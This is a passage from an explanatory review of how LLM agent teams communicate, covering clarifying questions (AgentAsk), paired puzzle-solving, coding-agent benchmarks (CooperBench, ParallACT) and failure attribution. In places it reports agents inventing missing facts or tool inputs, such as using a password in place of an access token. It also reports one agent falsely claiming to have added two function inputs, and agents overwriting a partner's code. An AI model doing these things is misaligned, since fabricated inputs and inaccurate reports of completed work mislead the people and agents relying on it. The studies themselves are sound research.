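Here e is 1 if the module asked a question and no uncertainty remained afterwards, −1 if it asked and uncertainty remained, and 0 if it did not ask. c counts the questions asked over the last few handoffs, f is a small bonus for correct format, and α and λ are weights. The first recent question carries no penalty, and each further one lowers the score by λ. With the default λ of 0.4, three questions in quick succession lower the score by a total of 0.8. At the end of the run, the module also receives a reward that depends on whether the team's answer is right.

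This score could apparently give the full reward to a needless question, because a question about a message that was already clear also leaves no uncertainty behind. The penalty for repeated questions is then the main deterrent to needless ones. If the module overlooks an error, it scores 0 at that handoff and loses reward only if the final answer is wrong.

### Gains in accuracy

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks without changing how they organise their agents. GPTSwarm treats a team as a network whose connections it can optimise, and AFlow searches for a good sequence of steps. MaAS chooses a team design for each question, and MasRouter chooses the agents' roles and models. Lin and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on five benchmarks, which were GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP for programming, and MMLU for general knowledge.

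The table shows the average accuracy over the five benchmarks without AgentAsk and the gain from adding it, in percentage points.

| Framework | Accuracy without AgentAsk | Gain, October 2025 | Gain, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | 78.5% | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| AFlow | 79.1% | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| MaAS | 80.0% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| MasRouter | 79.6% | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The gains in the revised version are four to seven times as large as those in the original, although the scores without AgentAsk are identical to two decimal places. Both versions describe the same basic method, so the reason for the increase is unclear. Another set of runs, with its own baselines, also showed gains of about three points, which makes a fluke less likely. But the size of the effect remains uncertain until another group repeats the experiment.

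The ACL abstract reports a gain of "up to 4.69%", which matches the average gain in MaAS when GPT-5 asks the questions. When the small module asks them instead, the gain in MaAS is 3.5 points.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. In MasRouter, AgentAsk eliminated 26% of the wrong answers on HumanEval but only 9% on MATH. Many of the MATH problems were probably too hard for GPT-4o-mini, no matter how clear the agents' messages were.

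According to the abstract, the extra cost and the extra delay are also both below 10%. In the detailed results for GPTSwarm, MaAS and MasRouter, the extra cost was 3.3% to 9.7%, but the extra delay exceeded 10% in five of the 15 combinations of framework and benchmark, and reached 19% in one. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the extra cost was 18% to 44% and the extra delay was 21% to 40%.

### What the ablations establish

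In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The table compares several ways of building the module by their averages over the five benchmarks in MasRouter.

| Model that asks the questions | Gain in points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full training | 3.3 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 0.5 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for the final answer | 0.3 | 39.3% |
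| Llama-3.2-3B, full training | 0.6 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no special training | 1.1 | 16.3% |
| GPT-5, no special training | 4.4 | 33.2% |

Rewarding the module at each handoff seems essential. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the module used far more resources and hardly helped. The three parts of the handoff score also appear to depend on each other, because removing any one reduced the gain from 3.3 points to between 0.9 and 1.4. Surprisingly, this holds even for the formatting bonus, perhaps because the software could not use badly formatted questions.

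The choice of small model matters just as much. Llama-3.2-3B gained only 0.6 points from the same training, so a developer who builds the module on another model can't count on a three-point gain.

Lin and colleagues also compare their training method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO scores are the same as those of the teams without AgentAsk in all 20 combinations of framework and benchmark. Either the module trained with PPO never changed an answer, or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table, so this comparison is best ignored.

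None of these experiments shows that the questions themselves improve accuracy. AgentAsk also gives an agent a second look at its message and a hint from another model about where to look. A fairer test would add one condition in which the sender is simply told to check its message again, and another in which the module states the suspected error instead of asking about it. If accuracy rose just as much in those conditions, the benefit would come from reviewing the message rather than from being asked a question.

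### When a question is worth asking

Even a helpful question takes tokens and time. It is worth asking if

pL > c

where p is the probability that the question prevents an error, L is the cost of that error, and c is the cost of asking.

In the Nairobi booking, suppose 3% of travellers have a problem with their documents that the records agent fails to mention, and a question would reveal it 60% of the time. Then p is 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018. If the ticket costs £900, the question saves £16.20 on average, far more than the 5p it costs in tokens. If an error only meant repeating a £1 search, the question would save 1.8p on average and would not be worth asking. The question breaks even when an error costs about £2.78.

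Questions can also introduce errors, for example when the other agent makes up an answer. If this happens with probability h, the condition becomes (p − h)L > c. When h is greater than p, asking does more harm than good, and the harm grows as the stakes rise.

The same rule gives a rough idea of when AgentAsk pays for itself. In MasRouter, it prevented about 3.3 wrong answers per 100 runs and made each run 5.8% more expensive. Leaving aside the delay, that is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a run. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions would prevent another 1.1 wrong answers per 100 runs but add a further 27% to the cost, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than about 25 times as much as a run.

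An agent has to estimate p before it knows the answer, which is the hard part. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks its user a question only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next tool call. An agent could apply the same test before asking a teammate. If every plausible reply would lead to the same action, p is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

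### How errors build up over ten handoffs

A small error rate becomes serious when work passes through many agents. Suppose a task has ten handoffs, each with a 5% chance of introducing an error, and any one error ruins the result. The probability of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If clarifying questions catch 60% of the errors, the error rate per handoff falls to 2%, and the probability of success rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

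A 60% catch rate is optimistic but not absurd. With the mix of errors in Lin and colleagues' logs, AgentAsk would resolve about 65% of them with one question if it noticed them all, but it presumably misses some.

The calculation assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent, but some tasks are more confusing than others, so errors tend to occur in the same tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are clear and have no handoff errors, while the other half have an error rate of 10% per handoff. The average rate is still 5%, but the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 67%. Questions that catch 60% of the errors would raise it to 83%, a gain of 16 points instead of 22. The calculation also assumes that every error is fatal, which is pessimistic because a later agent may notice a mistake and repair it.

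These gains are much larger than the three points Lin and colleagues measured. Their agent teams may have had fewer handoffs, and many of the teams' wrong answers must have come from faulty reasoning within a single agent.

### Pairs of agents with half the facts each

A better test of questions between agents gives each agent facts that the other lacks. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of 32 puzzles between two agents running on the same model, so that neither could find the answer alone. The puzzles covered spatial problems such as finding a path, relational questions, and problems whose answer must satisfy several constraints. The agents could exchange up to 50 messages. The "collaboration tax" is the average score of a single agent with all the facts minus the average score of the pair.

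All 11 models did worse in pairs than alone. The weakest lost about half of their solo success, and stronger models lost less. The set includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the difficulty also affects models released after 2024.

An LLM annotator checked whether at least one agent in each pair had asked the other for a specific fact. Successful pairs did this more often than unsuccessful ones. The difference was largest in puzzles with constraints, where successful pairs asked about limits and rules in the other half of the problem. It was smaller in the other puzzles because agents often sent their partner everything they had without being asked.

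This pattern alone doesn't show that questions help, since better models may simply ask more. Sun and colleagues therefore added four instructions to the prompts, telling the agents to base their claims on facts one of them had been given, ask for missing facts, combine both halves of the information, and recalculate an answer before accepting it. The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. The table shows how much of the gap between pairs and single agents each set of instructions closed.

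| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraints | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.1% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 38.3% |
| Without "ask for missing facts" | 12.1% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Without "use only given facts" | 37.3% | −2.4% | 45.6% | 27.7% |
| Without "combine both halves" | 30.3% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 36.3% |
| Without "recalculate" | 2.3% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 9.9% |

Without the instruction to ask, the overall improvement fell by half, from 38.3% ± 14.1 to 18.4% ± 13.4, and it fell by about half or more in each type of puzzle. This is more direct evidence that questions help than AgentAsk provides, because the other three instructions stayed the same. However, the estimates are imprecise, and these 95% confidence intervals overlap.

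Leaving out the instruction to recalculate hurt performance even more. Getting a fact from a partner apparently has limited use if the agent then accepts the partner's answer without working through it. Sun and colleagues did not test the instruction to ask without the other instructions, so it may be less effective alone.

### Why agents do not ask

Training is one plausible reason agents don't ask for missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* argues that developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one. If graders prefer complete answers, a model may learn to guess confidently instead of asking. AgentAsk shows that training can make a small model better at asking, but not that ordinary training caused the problem. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, reward only one of them for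 complete answers, and count how often each asks for a missing fact.

Some systems give agents no way to ask. *Drift-Bench* (2026) contrasts agents that only carry out commands with agents that have five extra communication tools, which let them request a missing value, offer a choice between interpretations, propose an alternative, confirm a risky action or report an obstacle. But a missing channel can't fully explain why agents don't ask, because Sun and colleagues' agents could write to each other freely and many pairs still failed to ask.

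An agent may also fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, and some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In *Ask or Assume* (2026), a team of agents separates the search for missing details from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team solved 69.4% of incompletely described coding tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. Making the search a separate job seems to help, although the team may also have benefited from the extra computation.

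*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites tests in which models recognised that a request was ambiguous but still struggled to ask a good question about it. It also cites tests in which agents tended to make up missing inputs for their tools, much as the AppWorld agent used a password in place of an access token.

A form can make some gaps easier to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical contractor who tells a company chatbot that they need to fly to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see that the fields for departure airport and cabin class were empty and know to stop and ask. But a form reveals only the gaps its designer thought of. In the withholding version of the Nairobi booking, the form had no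 field for the passport's expiry date, so the booking agent could fill in every field and still buy a useless ticket.

### Needless questions, loops and invented answers

Asking too many questions can be almost as unhelpful as asking none. The version of AgentAsk that learned only from final answers may have asked too many, although its high cost could also come from longer questions. In the full version, raising the penalty for repeated questions from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the extra cost from 5.6% to 3.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.85% to 94.38%, so some of the questions it prevented must have been useful.

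Compound questions are harder to answer completely. If the booking agent asks whether the passport is valid and which airport the traveller prefers, the records agent may name an airport and overlook the passport. ChatDev avoids this by dealing with one detail at a time. AgentAsk's instructions call for a single short question, but in the egg hunt it asks about two equations at once. The agent answers both, though an agent with more to do might have missed one.

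Asking one thing at a time requires more rounds, which gives agents more chances to get stuck. Qian and colleagues found that agents in long exchanges may swap roles by mistake, repeat instructions or send replies with no real content. An assistant that takes over the questioning could easily add to this confusion. ChatDev limits the length of each conversation and gives both agents explicit rules for ending it. Without a limit, two agents could keep asking each other for a fact that neither has.

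Asking a clarifying question may be worse than not asking if the other agent makes up the answer. Suppose the booking agent asks for the expiry date, but the records agent has only the passport number. If the records agent invented a date, the booking agent would think it came from an agent that had seen the passport. Before asking, the booking agent could at least see that the date was missing.

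Sun and colleagues' results suggest this danger is real. On relational puzzles, the improvement from the four instructions disappeared when the researchers removed the rule against unsupported claims, even though the agents were still told to ask questions. The experiment doesn't show how many of the invented facts came in reply to questions, but it suggests that developers should give agents a clear way to answer "I don't know". The records agent could then send the question on to the traveller. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received, so that investigators can trace where an invented fact entered the run.

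## Two coding agents working on the same codebase

In the handoffs that AgentAsk monitors, one agent receives another's work before building on it, but agents that change the same software at the same time do not. Each works on its own copy, called a branch, and a tool such as Git merges the changes afterwards. Git compares text, so it reports a conflict if both agents have changed the same block of lines. It combines changes to different blocks without a warning, even if one agent has renamed a function that the other still calls. The agents therefore need to agree on how the finished code should behave as well as on who edits which lines.

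*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether two coding agents can coordinate their work on the same codebase by sending each other messages. It found that two agents usually do worse than one agent that does all the work.

### How CooperBench works

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents running on the same model start from the same version of a library. Each receives a description of one feature to build and can't see its partner's description or branch. The agents can edit files, run code and message each other at any time. A message enters the recipient's context at the recipient's next step.

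When both agents have finished, the software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes every test. If an ordinary Git merge doesn't produce working code, the software tries keeping both sides of each conflict, then uses a small language model to tidy up what remains. A difference in indentation alone should therefore not cause a pair to fail.

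The features are small, and the researchers' own solutions change an average of 52 lines. Each group of features also has a joint solution, which shows that the features can coexist. But the researchers chose features that were likely to overlap, and their separate solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents handle overlaps, not how often overlaps occur in ordinary projects.

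The table compares the pairs with a single agent that builds both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

All five models did worse in pairs than alone, and across the five, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's abstract gives the average loss as 30%, and another calculation in the paper, which weights each level of difficulty equally, gives 41%.

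The version of the paper for COLM, a conference held in October 2026, considers whether the loss only means that some agents could not build their own feature, or that dividing such closely connected work is a bad idea for anyone. Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints as the agents, which solved three out of ten.

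In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent presumably meant another feature had to pass its tests, so success might have fallen even if the larger teams had coordinated as well as the pairs.

### Two options for one function

One of the failed tasks concerns Jinja2, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" are different groups. The option had to be `False` by default, so that `groupby` would ignore case unless told otherwise, as the library's existing sort function does. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the function's signature, the list of inputs in its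 opening lines, so both agents had to edit the same place.

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about locations in the file. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230, and Agent 2 promised to wait. Agent 1 then told Agent 2 to add `reverse` immediately after `case_sensitive`. But Agent 2 couldn't see Agent 1's branch, and its own copy of the function had no `case_sensitive`.

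Agent 2 therefore added both options. In its status message, it wrongly gave the default for `case_sensitive` as `True`, and Agent 1 did not correct it. The agents had agreed on where to put the options, but they now had two versions of the same signature and different ideas about what the function should do, and the task failed.

All three communication failures may have occurred here. Agent 2's instructions did not describe the option it was writing, and it could have asked for the default. Agent 1 had the right value in its context. According to Khatua and colleagues, it mentioned that the default should match the sort function, but the agents never discussed the value itself. Depending on how clear that mention was, either Agent 1 withheld the value or Agent 2 ignored what Agent 1 said. Agent 1 also seems to have ignored the status message containing `True`, since it said nothing despite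 having everything it needed to notice the mistake.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. However, their prompt encouraged this. It included instructions to prevent any merge conflicts, divide files by exact line numbers and finish with a status update, but none to agree on names, default values or behaviour. They report that improving the prompt helped only a little, but their changes were mainly meant to prevent conflicting edits. Testing a prompt that also required agents to agree on defaults would be easy and useful.

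### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without the message tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the software used only an ordinary Git merge and when it used all three ways of merging.

| Model | Git only, no messages | Git only, messages | All merges, no messages | All merges, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
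| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. With messages, GPT-5 and Claude pairs also solved more tasks when the software used only Git to merge their work, but this advantage disappeared once the software could resolve conflicts itself. The messages had mostly prevented problems that a better merge tool could fix. Developers who rely on Git alone might still benefit from having agents message each other.

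The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, split about equally between plans, questions and updates. Sending many messages does not show that they are useful. The same applies to the more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged in a study reported in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Pairs that sent early, specific messages had merge conflicts less often. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned line numbers more often and sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs with conflicts. Khatua and colleagues interpret questions as a symptom of trouble.

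In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, successful pairs asked more questions. The difference may come from the tasks. An agent in the puzzles needed facts that only its partner had, whereas coding agents may start asking questions only after they discover that their work overlaps. The coding figures also measure merge conflicts rather than success, and avoiding a conflict did not make a pair much more likely to succeed.

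### Wrong expectations, broken commitments and poor communication

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups.

| Cause | Share | Closest communication failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations: an agent acts as if its partner were not doing what it has clearly described | 42% | Ignored input |
| Broken commitments: an agent does not do what it promised | 32% | None |
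| Poor communication: information or answers are missing, vague or late | 26% | Mostly withholding, sometimes ignored input or failure to ask |

In one example of ignored input, an agent was adding a pattern to recognise GUIDs (a common type of identifier) inside curly braces. It told its partner to wait and warned that adding the same code on both branches would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the GUID pattern. The merged code kept the partner's version, which left out the braces, and the GUID tests failed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu says such exchanges surprised him because he had expected models that could speak English to coordinate more closely.

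Broken commitments do not fit any of the three failures. One agent promised to add two inputs to a function, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later reported with a tick that it had added both. After the merge, only `fallback_processor` was there. Its partner had received the report and did not question it, so the partner's mistake, if it made one, was to trust the report too much. The first agent withheld information only if it knew that `max_batch_size` was missing. It may have been mistaken, or the merge may have dropped the change.

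The last group is mixed. One agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and received no answer. The failure lies with the partner, which ignored the question and withheld its decision. In another task, the agents sent no messages, and their combined changes made the program crash when it loaded. Each could have described its plans or asked about the other's. A late message also counts as withholding if the sender could have sent it before its partner made the decision. Repetitive updates are different because they contain nothing new and mainly make useful messages harder to find.

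Ignored input therefore looks far more important here than in Cemri and colleagues' collection, but the two studies measure different things. With a sample of 50, the true share of wrong expectations could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and that of poor communication from 16% to 40%, so it isn't certain which is more common.

Withholding may also be undercounted. The researchers used GPT-5 to label visible symptoms in the full set of failures, and it agreed with human experts on 48 of 50 runs. But its instructions required evidence from the conversation before attributing a failure to coordination. If an agent never mentions a fact, there may be nothing to quote, and the failure looks like an ordinary coding error. The researchers used these labels as part of their evidence when they assigned causes.

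Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents form wrong expectations because developers train them not to rely on claims they cannot check. An agent can't check its partner's branch, so it may work as if the partner's changes did not exist. This explanation is plausible for the GUID example, but it doesn't explain why agents so often accept false reports of finished work.

A few pairs coordinated well. Some agreed on who would do what, and both agents confirmed it. Others divided a file into exact ranges of lines. In other pairs, one agent described two complete plans and its partner chose one, which settled what each would do. In all these cases, the agents made commitments specific enough to follow without seeing each other's code. Khatua and colleagues describe such behaviour as rare but take it as a sign that the models already have the ability to coordinate.

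### Newer models have the same problem

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested more recent models on ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 tasks. Each task simulates two developers who independently give their agents work on the same software. In contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code in ways that can't simply be combined, although one carefully written version could satisfy both developers. In complementary tasks, the agents write code that has to work together, so they must agree on an interface, such as the name of a function and the form of its result.

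The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The other figures are averages for three open-weight models, each tested in two coding tools on all the tasks.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
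| Pair, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Pair, aware but without messages | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Pair with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Pair with messages and set checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Pair with messages and both task descriptions | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

Exchanging messages helped a little, especially on complementary tasks, but increased token use. With the best messaging method, Opus 4.8 scored 32% on contradictory tasks, about half the single agent's score.

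Giving each agent its partner's task description helped much more. Forced disclosure in HiddenBench had a similar effect, with agents doing far better once the software shared the facts for them. But here the researchers also told both agents to solve the two problems together. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did all the work while the other withdrew, so part of the improvement came from one agent working alone.

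The Opus agents mostly discussed the right things. In contradictory tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and 59% led to a concrete agreement. Timing was a bigger problem. Agents had to fetch their messages from a shared file or an inbox, and they mainly did so at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit.

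When a message is lost or never read, the sender hasn't withheld information and the recipient hasn't ignored it. CooperBench delivered messages automatically, which could solve the problem of unread messages, but its pairs of agents still failed. In ParallACT, agents sometimes failed even after reaching an agreement. In some runs each agent left the merge to the other, and in others both avoided the disputed code.

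### Clear owners and shared plans

One remedy is to make a single agent responsible for the disputed code. When the Opus agents had both task descriptions, they assigned an owner in 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. The agents chose whether to assign an owner, so some of this difference may exist because they did so more often on easier tasks.

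Giving each agent its own files is not enough, because code in one file often depends on code in another. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) presents Co-Coder, a system that keeps closely connected code together when it divides the work. On DevEval, a set of programming projects, Co-Coder's average pass rate was 68.1%, compared with 57.7% when the work was divided by file and 54.1% for Claude Code's agent teams, whose members coordinated among themselves. Dividing the work by file did worse than Co-Coder partly because agents wrote interfaces that did not match. This suggests that a good division of work can remove much of the need for messages, at least when one system can plan the whole project.

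Shared plans also seem to help. CooperBench (2026), a results page published in May, compares several ways of organising agents on the benchmark. A single agent solved 56% of tasks, a pair sharing a Git repository solved 51%, and a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad solved 61%. These scores are higher than those in the original paper, so they are best compared with each other. The gap between the pair and the single agent is small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for the team's advantage is only slightly stronger.

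The team's communication protocol apparently added nothing, because the success rate was 62% without it. The team was also slower than the single agent, with a median run of 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds.

### Agreed interfaces

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) studies changes that merge without a conflict but do not work together. In its introductory example, one agent stores copies of prices in a cache so that the program does not have to look them up each time, and makes the existing update function delete outdated copies. The other agent adds a second update function that writes directly to the database. Each change works alone, but in the merged program the second function leaves the old copy in the cache, so a price may fall from 100 to 80 while customers still see 100.

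To test such failures, the researchers took 12 functions from Django, a Python web framework. A script changed a function's name, its required inputs or the type of its result, while an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged code failed in 97% of 108 runs, but when the agent received a short, accurate description of the change, 82% of runs succeeded.

This result suggests that agents can use the right information well if they get it in time. But a template produced these messages from a finished change. An agent in the middle of its work can often describe only what it plans to do, and CooperBench shows that such plans can be unreliable.

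The high failure rate also applies only to tasks designed to cause trouble. Xia and colleagues ran agents on 417 pairs of real Django changes that human developers had reviewed and accepted, and found one such failure in 834 runs. Review had probably removed many incompatibilities, so this figure may be no more typical of unreviewed work than the 97%.

### Tests, merge tools and taking turns

Tests help only if they cover the combined code. Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of Opus agents contradictory tasks, and gave each agent the tests for its own task. The pairs succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent given both tasks and all the tests. Each paired agent could pass its own tests without learning that its partner's code would break them.

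Tests on the merged code would reveal the conflict, but an agent would still have to repair it. In the original CooperBench experiments and in ParallACT's parallel runs, the agents stopped before the merge, so neither experiment shows how many failures they could have fixed with one more turn and the results of the failed tests. In ParallACT, a small merge model did some of the repair. Using it instead of Git raised success on contradictory tasks from 9% to 19% for open-weight agents unaware of each other.

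The simplest and most effective practical remedy in ParallACT was to have the second agent start from the first agent's finished code. Opus pairs working this way solved 54% of contradictory and 77% of complementary tasks, using about as many tokens as pairs working in parallel. But the second agent has to wait for the first, and with a hundred agents the queue would be very long.

Taking turns also doesn't stop one agent from undoing another's work. In contradictory tasks, the second Opus agent overwrote much of the first agent's code in 23% of handoffs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate across both kinds of task from 15% to 30%. Agents often compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and treated those edits as failed attempts. The history evidently didn't explain why their partner had made the changes, so a note stating the purpose of each edit might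 work better.

Other researchers want software to settle these questions before agents start editing. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, because agents work so quickly that a warning about a change may come too late. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) has agents claim tasks in records stored with the code, so that two agents are less likely to start the same job. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare which parts of the code they intend to change, and enforces those limits. It proposes testing this on 30 pairs of CooperBench features. Enforcement could stop an agent from editing code it had promised to leave alone, but would not make it finish the work it had promised.

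## Finding which agent and which message caused a failure

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and a developer needs to know which one to fix. Finding a mistake in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure, because even debates that end well nearly always contain mistakes. Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, agents were about 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result after the group had agreed too early.

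Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent, at which step, caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents, and three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. A program called CaptainAgent assembled most of the teams, one for each question, whose runs have at most ten logged steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

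### The decisive error

Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Keep every earlier step, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later steps to follow from it. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

In words, correcting it turns failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

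In the withholding version of the Nairobi booking, the decisive error is probably the records agent's reply. If the reply had included the expiry date, the booking agent would probably not have bought the ticket. This is uncertain because the definition doesn't specify how well the agents act after the correction. If they make no further mistakes, correcting almost any early error will make the run succeed, but if they act as they normally would, the same correction may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

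The experts judged from the logs what a correction would have changed. This took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Their guidelines also differ slightly from the definition. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious one, even if another agent's decisive error came earlier.

### Three ways of asking a model

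Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log as it grows and says after each step whether the latest action contains an error. It stops at the first error it finds.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then receives only that half, and continues until one step is left.

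The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged with equal weight over the two kinds of team and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but even the best method for finding the decisive steps was barely better than chance. On the longest Magentic-One logs, all three methods found almost none of them. A combined method, which chose the agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3% but used 1.7 times as many tokens as going step by step.

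These methods seem particularly unsuited to omissions. In the Nairobi booking, a model that checks one step at a time would find a reply with the correct name and passport number and no apparent error. Binary search could put the passport scan in one half of the log and the purchase in the other, so that neither half showed why the date mattered. A model that reads the whole log could connect the two, but that method was the worst at finding the step that caused the failure.

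### Failures that leave no message

When an agent withholds a fact, there is no message to identify as the cause. The guidelines for Who&When required the experts to choose a step taken by the responsible agent, so they had to link an omission to something the agent did. For the records agent, that step could be its incomplete reply or its opening of the scan, when it could first have written a warning.

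A missing question is even harder to place, because the booking agent could have asked at any point between reading the airline's form and paying. When an agent ignores input, there is a message containing that input, but the failure is in a later output that doesn't take it into account.

The visible error often comes later still, and another agent may make it. In the Nairobi example, the booking agent buys the ticket, but the trouble began with the records agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder early errors are to find in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. In Magentic-One runs, their method found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first.

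Another drawback of Who&When is that its logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything the agent had in its context, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the booking agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that the failure in at least 21% of the runs could not be reliably attributed from the logs alone.

The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. With GPT-4o as the judge, a method that looks up individual steps as needed found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs, accuracy fell to 56% for the agent and 19% for the step, so recording them is clearly worthwhile. The labels give only the agent and the step, so they can't be used to measure how well the method finds omissions.

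### Sender, receiver or designer

Three careful people could read the same trace of the Nairobi booking and blame three different parties. One might blame the records agent, which had the date and left it out. Another might say that an agent about to spend £900 should ask whether the passport is valid. The third might blame the developer, who told neither agent to check.

The argument for blaming the developer is strongest if the agents had no way to exchange the fact. If the software passes on only the name and passport number from the records agent's output, for example, it would drop even an explicit warning, so no change to the agents' behaviour would help. But the Who&When guidelines required experts to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so the experts could have blamed an agent for a fault in the design.

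The definition used can also change which agent is blamed. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent. Suppose the travel team had a checker that approved every purchase. Zhang and colleagues would still blame the records agent's reply, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker's approval. A developer might want both labels, since each suggests a sensible repair.

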